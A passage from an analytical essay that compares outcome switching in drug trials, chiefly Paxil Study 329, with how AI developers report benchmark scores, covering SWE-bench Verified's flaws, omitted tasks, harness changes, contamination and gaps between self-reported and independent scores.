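The missing ratings also matter less to users than the missing trials did to patients. An unpublished antidepressant trial contained evidence about a drug that doctors were prescribing, whereas most of Meta's private versions probably never became products. Their ratings would help readers estimate how much of the best version's score was due to luck, but new votes on the released model are a more direct way to measure that.

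A developer's internal tests are harder to investigate because no outside organization has a list of them. Outsiders may have to rely on what employees choose to reveal. In Llama 4's case, LeCun's remark about using different models for different benchmarks came nine months after the launch.

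## Paroxetine Study 329: outcomes changed after the results were known

In a 2004 lawsuit, a California law firm accused GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) of misrepresenting the safety and effectiveness of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in young people. GSK had to hand over its documents on Study 329, a trial in depressed adolescents that its predecessor SmithKline Beecham had sponsored. In *Clinical trials and drug promotion*, Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008) used these documents to trace how the trial's outcomes changed between the protocol and the journal article. Jureidini had reviewed the data for the law firm, so Mansfield, who had seen only the public documents, checked the draft.

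### Four outcomes dropped and four added

Twelve psychiatric centers in the United States and Canada enrolled 275 patients aged 12 to 18 in a double-blind trial between 1994 and 1997. For eight weeks, 93 took paroxetine, 95 took imipramine (an older antidepressant), and 87 took a placebo. The imipramine dose was high for adolescents, averaging 206 mg a day compared with 140 mg in six of the company's adult trials. About a third of the imipramine group dropped out because of adverse events. As in some antipsychotic trials, the dose may have made the older drug look worse than it was.

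The protocol named two primary outcomes, both based on the Hamilton depression scale (HAM-D), on which higher scores mean worse depression. One was the average change in score. The other was the share of "responders", patients whose score fell by at least half or ended at 8 or below. The protocol also named six secondary outcomes. Paroxetine did not differ significantly from placebo on any of the eight.

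Martin Keller of Brown University and his co-authors published the trial in July 2001 in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*. They concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in adolescents". Their article also reported eight outcomes, but only four of them came from the protocol. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if paroxetine worked no better than the placebo.

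| Outcome | In protocol | In article | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in HAM-D score (primary) | yes | yes | 0.13 |
| Responders (primary) | yes | yes | 0.11 |
| Depression section of a diagnostic interview | yes | yes | 0.07 |
| Average rating of overall improvement | yes | yes | 0.09 |
| Checklist of independent functioning | yes | no | 0.15 |
| Self-perception profile | yes | no | 0.54 |
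| Sickness impact scale | yes | no | 0.46 |
| Relapse during continued treatment | yes | no | 0.24 |
| HAM-D score of 8 or below | no | yes | 0.02 |
| Depressed-mood item of the HAM-D | no | yes | 0.001 |
| Depressed-mood item of the interview | no | yes | 0.05 |
| Top two ratings of overall improvement | no | yes | 0.02 |

All the significant results came from the four new outcomes. The company says they were in an analysis plan it wrote about two months before breaking the blind in October 1997, but it has never produced the plan. The surviving documents support only part of this account. The HAM-D cutoff and the top two improvement ratings appear in a document from April 1997. But the improvement ratings are missing from a January 1998 summary of the main results, and the interview's mood item first appears in November 1998. James McCafferty, a senior scientist at the company, later said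 the analysis had shown "a strong statistical trend and we were looking for corroborative evidence".

The article's wording made the change harder to notice. Early drafts used "remission" for a HAM-D score of 8 or below, which was also one of the two ways to count as a responder. A reviewer for *JAMA*, which rejected the article, pointed out the overlap. In later drafts the authors dropped the word "remission" but kept its favorable result where readers would expect the result for responders. They also wrongly listed response, a primary outcome, among the outcomes on which paroxetine beat placebo. The main results table gave all eight p-values correctly, so a careful reader could have found the error.

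### How many outcomes it takes to find a false positive

In the migraine example, 20 independent measurements of a useless pill had a 64% chance of yielding at least one false positive. With eight outcomes, the number in Study 329's protocol, the chance is 1 − 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or 34%. About half of these false positives would favor the placebo, so the chance of at least one favoring the drug is 18% for eight outcomes and 40% for 20.

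Outcomes in a depression trial are correlated, because a patient whose mood improves tends to do better on several scales at once. This correlation lowers the chance of at least one false positive. If the results follow a bell curve and every pair of the eight outcomes has a correlation of 0.5, the chance falls from 34% to about 25%. At a correlation of 0.8, it is about 16%. Eight perfectly correlated outcomes amount to a single test, so the chance is 5%.

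The average number of false positives per trial is 0.4 (8 × 0.05) however strongly the outcomes are correlated, but when they are correlated, the false positives are concentrated in fewer trials. Trials with at least one false positive have an average of 1.2 if the outcomes are independent and about 2.5 if the correlation is 0.8. Several significant results on similar scales are therefore much weaker evidence than the same number on unrelated scales.

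Jureidini and colleagues found that the company had tested at least 19 outcomes beyond the original eight, and that four of the 27 were significant. If the outcomes were independent and the drug had no effect, four or more significant results in its favor would occur only about 0.4% of the time. But the four outcomes overlap heavily: two come from the HAM-D and two measure depressed mood. Either a single chance difference between the groups or a small real effect could therefore have produced all four results.

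A common correction for multiple tests divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. With 27 tests the threshold is 0.0019, and only the HAM-D mood item, with a p-value of 0.001, would pass. That item is one question from a longer scale whose total score showed no significant benefit.

### The 2015 reanalysis

In 2013 a group of researchers asked drug companies to publish their missing trials and correct misleading articles, and offered to have outsiders do it if the companies would not. GSK did not agree to correct Study 329. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues therefore reanalyzed the trial in *Restoring Study 329* (2015), using the company's final report and individual patient data. After negotiations, GSK also gave them access to about 77,000 pages of case report forms, which the trial's doctors had filled in for each patient.

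"Restoring Study 329" followed the original protocol, which allowed researchers to compare two groups only if a test across all three was significant, and none was. Scores on the HAM-D depression scale fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine, 9.0 with imipramine and 9.1 with the placebo. Paroxetine's advantage over the placebo was 1.6 points, and the protocol had set 4 points as a clinically meaningful difference. In the paroxetine group, 67% of patients responded, compared with 55% in the placebo group.

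These figures match the company's own report, so the dispute over efficacy is about which outcomes should count. The trial also doesn't rule out a modest benefit from paroxetine, since the published standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.7 to 3.9 points for its advantage over placebo.

The findings on harms required more judgment. SmithKline Beecham had coded most suicidal thoughts and acts as "emotional lability". Le Noury and colleagues recoded the doctors' original descriptions without knowing which drug each patient had taken. They also included events that occurred while patients were coming off the drugs.

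| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behavior | Paroxetine (93) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

Grouping also hid harms. Keller and his co-authors counted psychiatric problems together with headaches and dizziness as "nervous system" events, and reported 115 with paroxetine and 65 with the placebo. Without the headaches and dizziness, the counts are 61 and 15, which raises the ratio from less than two to about four.

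The reanalysis has weaknesses. The team could view the case report forms only through a slow remote desktop, and they read 93 of the 275, mostly those of patients who had withdrawn. At least 1,000 pages were missing. Le Noury and colleagues disclose that one of them had testified against GSK in lawsuits over paroxetine and that another, Jureidini, had done paid work for the plaintiffs' lawyers. But GSK had approved their analysis plan in advance, and the warning about harms does not depend on their recoding, because the company's own report lists serious adverse events in 11 patients on paroxetine and two on the placebo.

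### GSK's reply and the article's status

GSK replied that the article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors" and denied that it was false or misleading. Keller and his co-authors had argued in 2003 that paroxetine worked and that the HAM-D was the wrong scale for detecting its effect. They may have been right about the scale, but testing this properly would have required a new trial with a different primary outcome.

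In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, including that it unlawfully promoted paroxetine for adolescents and helped prepare and distribute a misleading article, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

The journal has not retracted the article. On September 30, 2025, it added an expression of concern, a notice warning readers that a review is under way. The news story *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports an objection from Peter Doshi, an editor at *The BMJ*, that the notice does not specify the concerns. Weeks before the notice appeared, a lawyer had sued the journal's owner and publisher to force a retraction. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the lawyer had no standing to bring it, and the journal had not finished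 its review by then.

### How often trials change their outcomes

Study 329 is unusual mainly because outsiders know so much about it. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan et al., 2004) compared the protocols of about 100 trials with the published articles. In 62% of the trials, the primary outcomes did not match. The odds of being fully reported were more than twice as high for statistically significant efficacy outcomes as for nonsignificant ones.

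Mathieu and colleagues, in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2009), compared published outcomes with public registers instead of protocols. Of 147 adequately registered trials, 46 (31%) had a discrepancy in the primary outcome. They could judge the effect of the discrepancy in 23 of these, and in 19 of those 23 it favored a significant result.

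In late 2015 a team at Oxford checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) report that the articles left out 386 planned outcomes, including 19 primary ones, and added 365 outcomes (5.4 per trial) without declaring them as new.

The count doesn't measure how much these changes misled readers. Most of the missing outcomes were secondary, some may have appeared in later articles, and the team did not test whether the changes favored the treatments. But its coding seems reliable. The team posted all its data online and knows of only two errors among 756 discrepancies.

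Goldacre and colleagues sent letters about 58 of the trials to the journals, which published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. *The BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* posted all of theirs online.

The *New England Journal* said it lacked space to report every secondary outcome, but its articles reported about three undeclared new outcomes each. It added that interested readers could compare an article with the protocol, which took the Oxford team one to seven hours per trial. *JAMA* said that inaccurate registry entries were mainly a matter for the registries.

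Researchers without company funding also switch outcomes. The Cochrane review of company funding found no clear difference in selective outcome reporting between company-funded trials and others, though reviewers assess this inconsistently. Companies do better on a related measure, posting results publicly. Hughes, Van Bakel and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded Trials and Non Industry-Funded Trials*, found that 78% of company-funded trials in three leading journals had posted results on the US public register, compared with 41% of the others.

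### Declared and silent changes

The editors of *Annals* defended some changes on scientific grounds. They wrote that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". For example, researchers may learn during a trial that a questionnaire is unreliable or that the event they planned to count is too rare.

Study 329 itself included a defensible change. Recruitment was slow, so the company examined the scores of 189 patients without breaking the blind, which kept it from seeing which group was doing better. The scores varied less than expected, so a smaller trial could still detect a 4-point difference, and the company formally amended the protocol to lower the target to 275 patients.

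CONSORT, the guide to writing up trials, allows researchers to change outcomes after a trial begins if they report the change and explain why. Goldacre and colleagues therefore counted declared changes as correct reporting. They added two outcomes to their own study and said so in the article. In the trials they checked, authors had declared only 14% of the new outcomes.

A declared change can still be self-serving, but readers can allow for it. To detect an undeclared change, they need a dated copy of the original plan, which for most trials means an entry in a public register. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a publicly available protocol that predated the trial.

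## SWE-bench Verified: tasks, settings and benchmarks that changed

Researchers had Study 329's protocol, so they could show that its outcomes had changed. AI developers rarely publish a plan before testing a model, so the closest substitute is a benchmark they report at successive launches. For coding, that benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. OpenAI helped create it in August 2024, used it to promote several models and abandoned it in February 2026. In between, OpenAI changed which tasks it ran and how it ran them.

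### From release to retirement

Each task comes from a bug report or change request in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, and edits the code to solve the problem. Hidden tests then check whether the edit solved the problem and whether it broke anything else. The model gets credit only if its code passes every test.

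The original SWE-bench, from 2023, had many unfair tasks. In one, the bug report described a setting that had no effect, but the hidden tests required a warning whose exact wording was not in the report. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI excluded it if any of them found a serious problem. This removed 68% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original.

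Most of the 500 tasks are small. The reviewers estimated that 196 would take less than 15 minutes to fix and only 45 would take more than an hour. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) called the benchmark one of the best public tests of AI coding agents, but said it was limited to simple bug fixes in familiar projects.

By February 2026 the best reported score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were the models' fault or the benchmark's. It took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws. That is 82 tasks:

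- In 49 (35.5%), the tests rejected correct solutions that lacked some unstated detail, such as a function with a particular name.
- In 26 (18.8%), the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a fix for three.
- The other seven (5.1%) had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited the tasks most likely to be faulty. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the 500, which is still more than the 5 to 10% error rate Epoch AI estimated earlier.

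OpenAI also found contamination. It had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, to see whether they could reproduce details they had not been given. All three did so for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced the description and the exact lines of the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reproduced a complete fix from a short hint. But OpenAI published only examples, not the number of tasks each model could reproduce details from. It also wrote, without giving a figure, that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen in training.

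OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that tracks models' scores, also switched. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that models were approaching the ceiling of earlier benchmarks.

In July 2026 OpenAI audited Pro's public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them (27.4%) broken, and human engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be. Some tests let incomplete fixes pass, so a broken task could raise a model's score as well as lower it. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and retracts its recommendation five months after making it.

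Other developers did not follow OpenAI's advice immediately. A June table from R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's SWE-bench Verified scores of 95.5% for Mythos 5 and 95.0% for Fable 5, and their Pro scores of 80.3% and 80.0%. It lists a Pro score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but no Verified score. By September, the launches of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both featured Terminal-Bench 4.0.

Developers also report scores on internal benchmarks that nobody else can run. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives the example of "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for its predecessor. OpenAI did not disclose what the tasks were or how it checked them.

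### The 23 missing tasks

When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it scored them on 477 of the 500 tasks. It said that the other 23 did not work on its infrastructure. If a model's score on the 477 tasks is *s*, and it would have solved *k* of the missing 23, its score on the full set is

(477*s* + *k*) / 500

A score of 70% on 477 tasks means the model solved about 334. Its score on the full set of 500 would be between 66.8%, if it failed all 23 missing tasks, and 71.4%, if it solved them all. The score would stay at 70% if the model solved about 16 of the 23.

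OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* notes that the model's score of 54.6% would fall to 52.1% in the worst case, if the 23 omitted tasks counted as failures. OpenAI omitted the same tasks for GPT-5 and again listed them by name, but *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) does not give a worst-case score.

| Model | Score on 477 tasks | Possible range on all 500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | 52.1–56.7% |
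| o4-mini | 68.1% | 65.0–69.6% |
| o3 | 69.1% | 65.9–70.5% |
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 71.5–76.1% |

GPT-5 would beat o3 on the full set regardless of how either model did on the 23 missing tasks. The order of o3 and o4-mini is less certain, because o4-mini would move ahead if it solved five more of those tasks than o3.

The real effect is probably much smaller than these ranges. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch excludes 16 tasks from its own tests for similar reasons. Leaving them out would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%. OpenAI's list of 23 tasks is different, but there is no sign that those tasks are unusually hard or easy.

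The omission matters more in comparisons between companies. Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then fixed the technical problems and ran all 500 for later models. A table with both companies' scores therefore compares results on different sets of tasks.

This is a poor example of outcome switching. OpenAI disclosed the omission, named the tasks and used the same 477 for each of these models. Nothing suggests that it chose the tasks after seeing which ones its models failed.

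### Changing how the test works

OpenAI also changed its harness and how it calculated scores. For models before o3-mini, it used an open-source harness called Agentless and gave the model five tries at each task. According to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, the score was the average over only the tries that produced any code. If three tries produced no code, one produced a wrong fix and one a correct fix, the model would get 50% credit for the task, although only one try in five had succeeded. From o3-mini on, OpenAI used an in-house harness and averaged four tries. Both methods are called "pass@1", meaning the chance of solving a task in one attempt.

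The system card explains this change, but the launch announcements explain less. The GPT-4.1 announcement reports a 21.4-point improvement over GPT-4o's 33.2%, a score it attributes to the November 2024 version. OpenAI had already published the same score in August 2024 for an older version of GPT-4o, using Agentless, the harness where that version did best out of several. The two versions may have scored the same by coincidence. If OpenAI reused the old result, the 21.4 points also include the effects of a new harness and a different task set.

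OpenAI added a short prompt telling GPT-5 to check its solutions thoroughly. The company disclosed this and said the same prompt had not helped o3, which makes the comparison with o3 fairer. It did not say how many prompts it had tried.

In 2024, GPT-4's scores on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness. Epoch AI also cites an OpenAI estimate that scores on SWE-bench Verified rise by up to 3% when the harness calls the model through OpenAI's newer interface.

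A developer can also run a model several times on each task and submit only the most promising answer. Suppose a model always solves 60% of the tasks, solves another 20% half of the time and never solves the rest. With one attempt per task, it scores 70% on average. With five attempts and a perfect way of choosing among them, it would score 79.4%. A real system chooses less well because it has no access to the hidden tests, but it can still gain several points. SWE-bench's main leaderboard includes both these systems and simple ones, while its separate "Bash Only" ranking compares models run in the same setup.

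Independent testers change their settings too. Epoch AI upgraded its harness in February 2026, which raised models' scores significantly. It reran the key models, numbered and dated the new version, and stopped showing the old results by default, so readers can tell which scores are comparable.

### Picking a prompt

The best evidence on whether published scores come from favorable settings concerns embedding models, a different kind of AI. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Search engines use these models to find relevant documents. Many embedding models also accept a short prompt describing the task, and MTEB, a popular leaderboard, tests each model with a single prompt per task.

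In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six such models on 11 datasets. They used AI models to write about 40 plausible prompts for each dataset and compared the resulting scores with the published score. If developers had picked their prompts at random, the published score would be above the median about half the time, but for most of the models it was above the median more often.

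A little selection is enough to produce this result. A developer who tries two prompts and reports the better score will report one above the median 75% of the time, and with three prompts this rises to 87.5%.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen compare this with p-hacking, or trying several analyses of the same data and reporting one with a statistically significant result. A researcher might add or drop a few patients, or try different ways of handling dropouts, until the p-value falls below 0.05. The researcher may not intend to mislead anyone, and the same is true of a developer who reports whichever prompt worked best during development.

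But the study does not show that developers tried several prompts. They may have trained a model with the prompt they later published, which would make that prompt work unusually well even if they tried no others. The published prompt also made some models look worse. The three BGE models used one prompt, written for searching passages, on all 11 datasets, including one for identifying the sentiment of tweets. Their published scores were near the bottom of the range on several datasets.

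Choosing prompts could also change the leaderboard. The largest BGE model rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompts and the others kept their published ones. But when Kostiuk and Enevoldsen repeated the analysis on resampled tasks and prompts, the model's average rank improved only from 4.1 to 3.9. Any of the six models could reach first place if it had its best prompts and the others had their worst, but developers don't control their rivals' prompts on a real leaderboard.

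A favorable prompt also differs from p-hacking because users can benefit from it. P-hacking can make a useless drug look effective without helping patients. If a developer publishes its prompt, customers can use it and get most of the improvement, which Kostiuk and Enevoldsen put at up to 10 percentage points. Customers who write their own prompts will probably get lower scores. The study covered only small models and English text, so the effect may differ for the large models that companies sell as coding assistants.

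### Switching without a plan

Outsiders can see what a developer reported at an earlier launch, but not what it planned to report this time, so they usually cannot prove outcome switching. Even when OpenAI revised Astra's launch table, it changed published scores rather than departing from a known plan. Some researchers propose registering evaluations in advance, which would make switching possible to detect.

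OpenAI's change from SWE-bench Verified to Pro is one of the clearer cases, because the company had said in 2024 that it would use Verified to track how well its models could work autonomously. When it stopped using Verified, it announced the change and explained why, as researchers should under the CONSORT guidelines when they change a trial's outcomes.

Retiring a broken benchmark may be better than continuing to publish its scores, and OpenAI gave its reason publicly. If it had left the benchmark out of GPT-5.5's launch without explanation, readers could not have known whether the test was faulty or the model had done badly.

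The switch to Pro did not make OpenAI look better than Anthropic. In R&D World's table, GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on Pro, behind Opus 4.8 at 69.2% and Fable 5 at 80.0%. But when OpenAI withdrew its support for Pro in July, the decision was convenient, because a competitor had recently been far ahead on that test. That does not make the audit wrong, but it gives outsiders a reason to check it.

Outsiders can check only part of OpenAI's audits. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task in either audit, although it had released all the reviewers' ratings in 2024. With those verdicts, anyone could recalculate the models' scores on the sound tasks alone. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should include audit results and, if some tasks are known to be faulty, a second score for the cleaner tasks.

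### When the model has seen the test

A language model can learn a benchmark's answers during training, a problem drug trials don't have because a drug can't learn from a protocol or an earlier trial. SWE-bench's tasks come from popular public projects, and developers train models on large amounts of public code, which can include the fixes and the discussions about them. OpenAI warned in 2024 that models had probably seen some of the tasks.

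The nearest counterpart to contamination in medicine may be a trial that enrolls patients who have already done well on the drug. But the sponsor decides whom to enroll and can describe the rule in its report, while contamination can happen without the developer noticing.

A model can benefit from memorized information without reproducing the whole fix. One task required a new setting called `edit_only`, which was not in the description. GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that a later version had introduced such a setting, and correctly predicted that the hidden tests would check for it. That knowledge is useful to programmers working on the same project, but it will not help a company whose code is private.

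The size of the effect is unknown, but OpenAI's audit allows a rough check. If the 82 flawed tasks were truly impossible to solve from their descriptions, no model could score above 83.6% without some other source of information. *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard from the testing company Vals AI, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% as of September 1, 2026. That means the model failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have guessed some of the missing requirements, and the reviewers may have been too strict, since OpenAI called the tasks "extremely difficult or impossible". Memory is a likely explanation for many of the other passes.

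Vals AI is independent of Anthropic and ran all the models in the same harness, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2%. Using the same harness removes most differences in settings but not contamination, because the memorized answers are stored in the model and inflate its score no matter who runs the tasks. Repeating a drug trial is a better check because it involves new patients.

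Epoch AI blocks internet access during its tests and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the fix, so that a model can't look up the answer. A model could still reproduce the fix if the model's training data included it.

Testing for contamination requires new tasks, or a comparison between tasks the model has probably seen and tasks it has not. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two older coding benchmarks, in which models did 32 to 62.5% better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones. Problems that appear often online may also be easier, which could explain part of that gap. Fable 5 scored 15 points lower on Pro than on Verified, but this does not prove contamination either, because Pro's tasks are harder and have flaws of their own.

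Some developers now screen for memorization themselves. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7, it published scores on SWE-bench Verified and Pro and disclosed in a footnote that its screens had flagged some of the problems in those benchmarks. OpenAI published GPT-5.5's Pro score with a similar warning.

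## The same models scored by developers and by outsiders

Most studies of industry funding in medicine compare different trials, so a sponsor's better results may partly reflect better drugs. AI researchers can avoid that problem by using matched pairs, each consisting of one self-reported and one independent score for the same model on the same benchmark. If developers' scores are higher on average across many pairs, the quality of their models cannot be the reason. Both scores in a matched pair usually come from the same questions, whereas even Oostrom's comparisons of the same two drugs involved different patients in each trial.

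The result is an average gap in percentage points, so it is not directly comparable to Cochrane's risk ratio of 1.27. That ratio measures how much more often company-funded studies have favorable results than other studies do, not how much they overstate their results.

### Eight models on one science test

Epoch AI checked developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. For each developer it tracks, it chose the best model it had tested itself, then looked up the developer's reported score in the launch paper, blog post or documentation. The models date from 2023 to 2025.

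| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
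| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

Both sets of scores rank the eight models in the same order. Epoch AI tested each gap by dividing it by the standard error of Epoch AI's score, which measures how far chance typically moves that score. For GPT-5, the gap of 1.2 divided by the standard error of 2.2 is 0.55. A result beyond 1.96 in either direction would be statistically significant, and none of the eight exceeded 1. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

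The eight tests are too weak to support that conclusion. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a gap has to exceed about 4 to 6 points to be statistically significant. If every developer overstated its score by 2 points, each test would have only a 10 to 17% chance of detecting it, and there would be about a 35% chance that none of the eight detected it.

Pooling the gaps gives a more precise answer. They add up to 5.3 points, so the mean is 0.7. The standard error of the mean is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, divided by the number of models:

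√58.5 / 8 ≈ 0.96

The 95% interval therefore runs from about −1.2 to +2.5 points. These models' GPQA scores are compatible with no bias or with an average overstatement of 2 points, but not with an average overstatement of 5 points.

One of the eight scores was not self-reported. Mistral had not published a GPQA result, so Epoch AI used a third party's score that Mistral had endorsed. Without Mistral, the mean gap is +1.1 points (−0.9 to +3.1), and six of the seven gaps are positive. If each gap were equally likely to be positive or negative, six or more would be positive about 6% of the time.

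The interval is probably too wide. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, which gives 3,168 answers. If it did so for GPT-5, luck in individual runs would account for an error of at most 0.6 points. Most of the 2.2-point error would then come from the choice of questions, since another set might have been easier or harder. But the developer used the same questions, so that error largely cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The developer's score also contains some luck, which Epoch AI's test leaves out, so the correct interval depends on how many runs each developer averaged.

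### 194 pairs and a five-point gap

Sam Donahue found a much larger gap as a fellow of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which supports work on AI safety and governance. He reports on the project's website, *Close, But How Close?* (2026), that developers' scores were on average 5.0 points higher than independent ones across 194 verified pairs (95% interval 3.51 to 6.55).

Donahue combined three databases. LLM Stats, which collects scores from developers' papers and announcements, supplied 2,315 self-reported scores. Artificial Analysis supplied 5,031 scores from its own tests, and Epoch AI supplied 353 scores, about half of them from developers. Fewer than one in ten of the self-reported scores could be matched into a verified pair. The others were left out mostly because only one source had measured the benchmark.

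SPAR's *How We Built This* explains how the scores were matched. The databases use different names for the same model, such as "GPT-5 (high)" and "gpt-5-high", so a language model grouped the names and rated its confidence in each match from 0 to 1. If the rating was below 0.85, the software asked the language model three more times, with increasing randomness, and accepted the match automatically only if all three answers agreed. The software matched benchmarks the same way, keeping the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition, separate. It then checked whether the prompts, scoring and tools were the same, relying on a language model's judgment where the databases lacked the details.

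The project's main purpose was to compare American and Chinese AI. Donahue found no significant difference in how much the two countries' developers overstated their scores. The website's home page gives a p-value of 0.29, but *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) gives 0.13. The two pages also give different numbers of models (447 and 449) and benchmarks (291 and 350), so they may describe different versions of the analysis. Neither p-value is significant, but that does not prove that the two groups overstate their scores equally.

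He estimates the American lead at 1.4 to 6.8%, depending on the measure, and says the lowest figure is low because it leaves out self-reported scores. That explanation is doubtful, because the highest figure comes from Artificial Analysis's index, which also uses independent tests. And if developers in both countries overstate their scores by the same amount, leaving them out should not shrink the lead.

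Donahue acknowledges weaknesses in his method. An audit found 27 problems, including a bias toward reasoning models in choosing model versions, rough conversions between scoring scales and arbitrary thresholds for outliers. A single language model, Gemini 3 Flash, gave all three answers used to verify the matches, so they could share a mistake. The software also set aside pairs whose gap was more than three standard deviations from the benchmark's mean. This keeps out data-entry errors, but it could also remove the worst genuine overstatements.

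The methodology page also seems to contradict the main result. Its example is MiMo-V2-Flash, whose developer reported 83.7% on GPQA Diamond, while Artificial Analysis reported 83.5%. The page calls this 0.2-point gap typical of the mean, but the mean gap is 25 times larger.

A skewed distribution could partly reconcile the two figures. The width of Donahue's interval implies that individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and according to the home page, they skew toward large overstatements. If 70% of pairs had an average gap of 0.2 points and the other 30% had an average of 16, the overall mean would be about 5. A gap of 0.2 would then be typical of most pairs, but the mean would still be much higher. The sentence on the methodology page may also be wrong. The median gap would help settle this, but the website's headline figures include only the mean.

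### Why the two estimates differ

The two intervals do not overlap, so the difference between 0.7 and 5.0 is unlikely to be due to chance. The choice of benchmarks may explain much of it. A multiple-choice test like GPQA Diamond leaves a tester relatively few decisions. Nearly all of Donahue's independent scores came from Artificial Analysis, which also tests coding, command-line work and customer-service agents, according to *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026). On those tests, a model's tools, time limits and number of attempts can greatly affect its score. Donahue's MiMo example is a GPQA score, and its small gap is consistent with Epoch AI's results.

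The models also differ. Epoch AI chose each developer's best model, while Donahue's databases include many smaller, less capable ones, which may have more trouble with an outsider's standard harness.

Some of Donahue's pairs may not be true matches. A developer might report its model's score at maximum effort, while an outside database lists scores for the same model at several effort levels. If the software pairs the maximum-effort score with an independent score at a lower setting, it will find a gap even if both scores are accurate. The opposite mistake would make the developer appear to understate its results. The audit's finding about reasoning models suggests that such errors occurred, but it doesn't show which way they moved the average.

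The settings are difficult to check because they are often missing from the public record. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined 180 combinations of model and benchmark that had scores from both the developer and an outsider. They searched each score's record for basic details needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls randomness. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of these details and the developers' records contained none. Developers may have published some of them in documents that nobody had added to the database. Still, Donahue's software could hardly have confirmed the settings for most of its 194 pairs.

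The 5.0 points are therefore better evidence of a difference between published scores than of bias by developers. Epoch AI's comparison is cleaner, but it covers a single benchmark and no model newer than 2025. It also leaves out disputes over harder tests, such as FrontierMath, where Epoch AI's score for o3 was far below OpenAI's. Together, the two studies suggest that developers' GPQA scores are roughly right, but that their scores on other benchmarks may be several points higher than outsiders would obtain, for reasons that nobody has yet separated.

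### How many scores have an independent match

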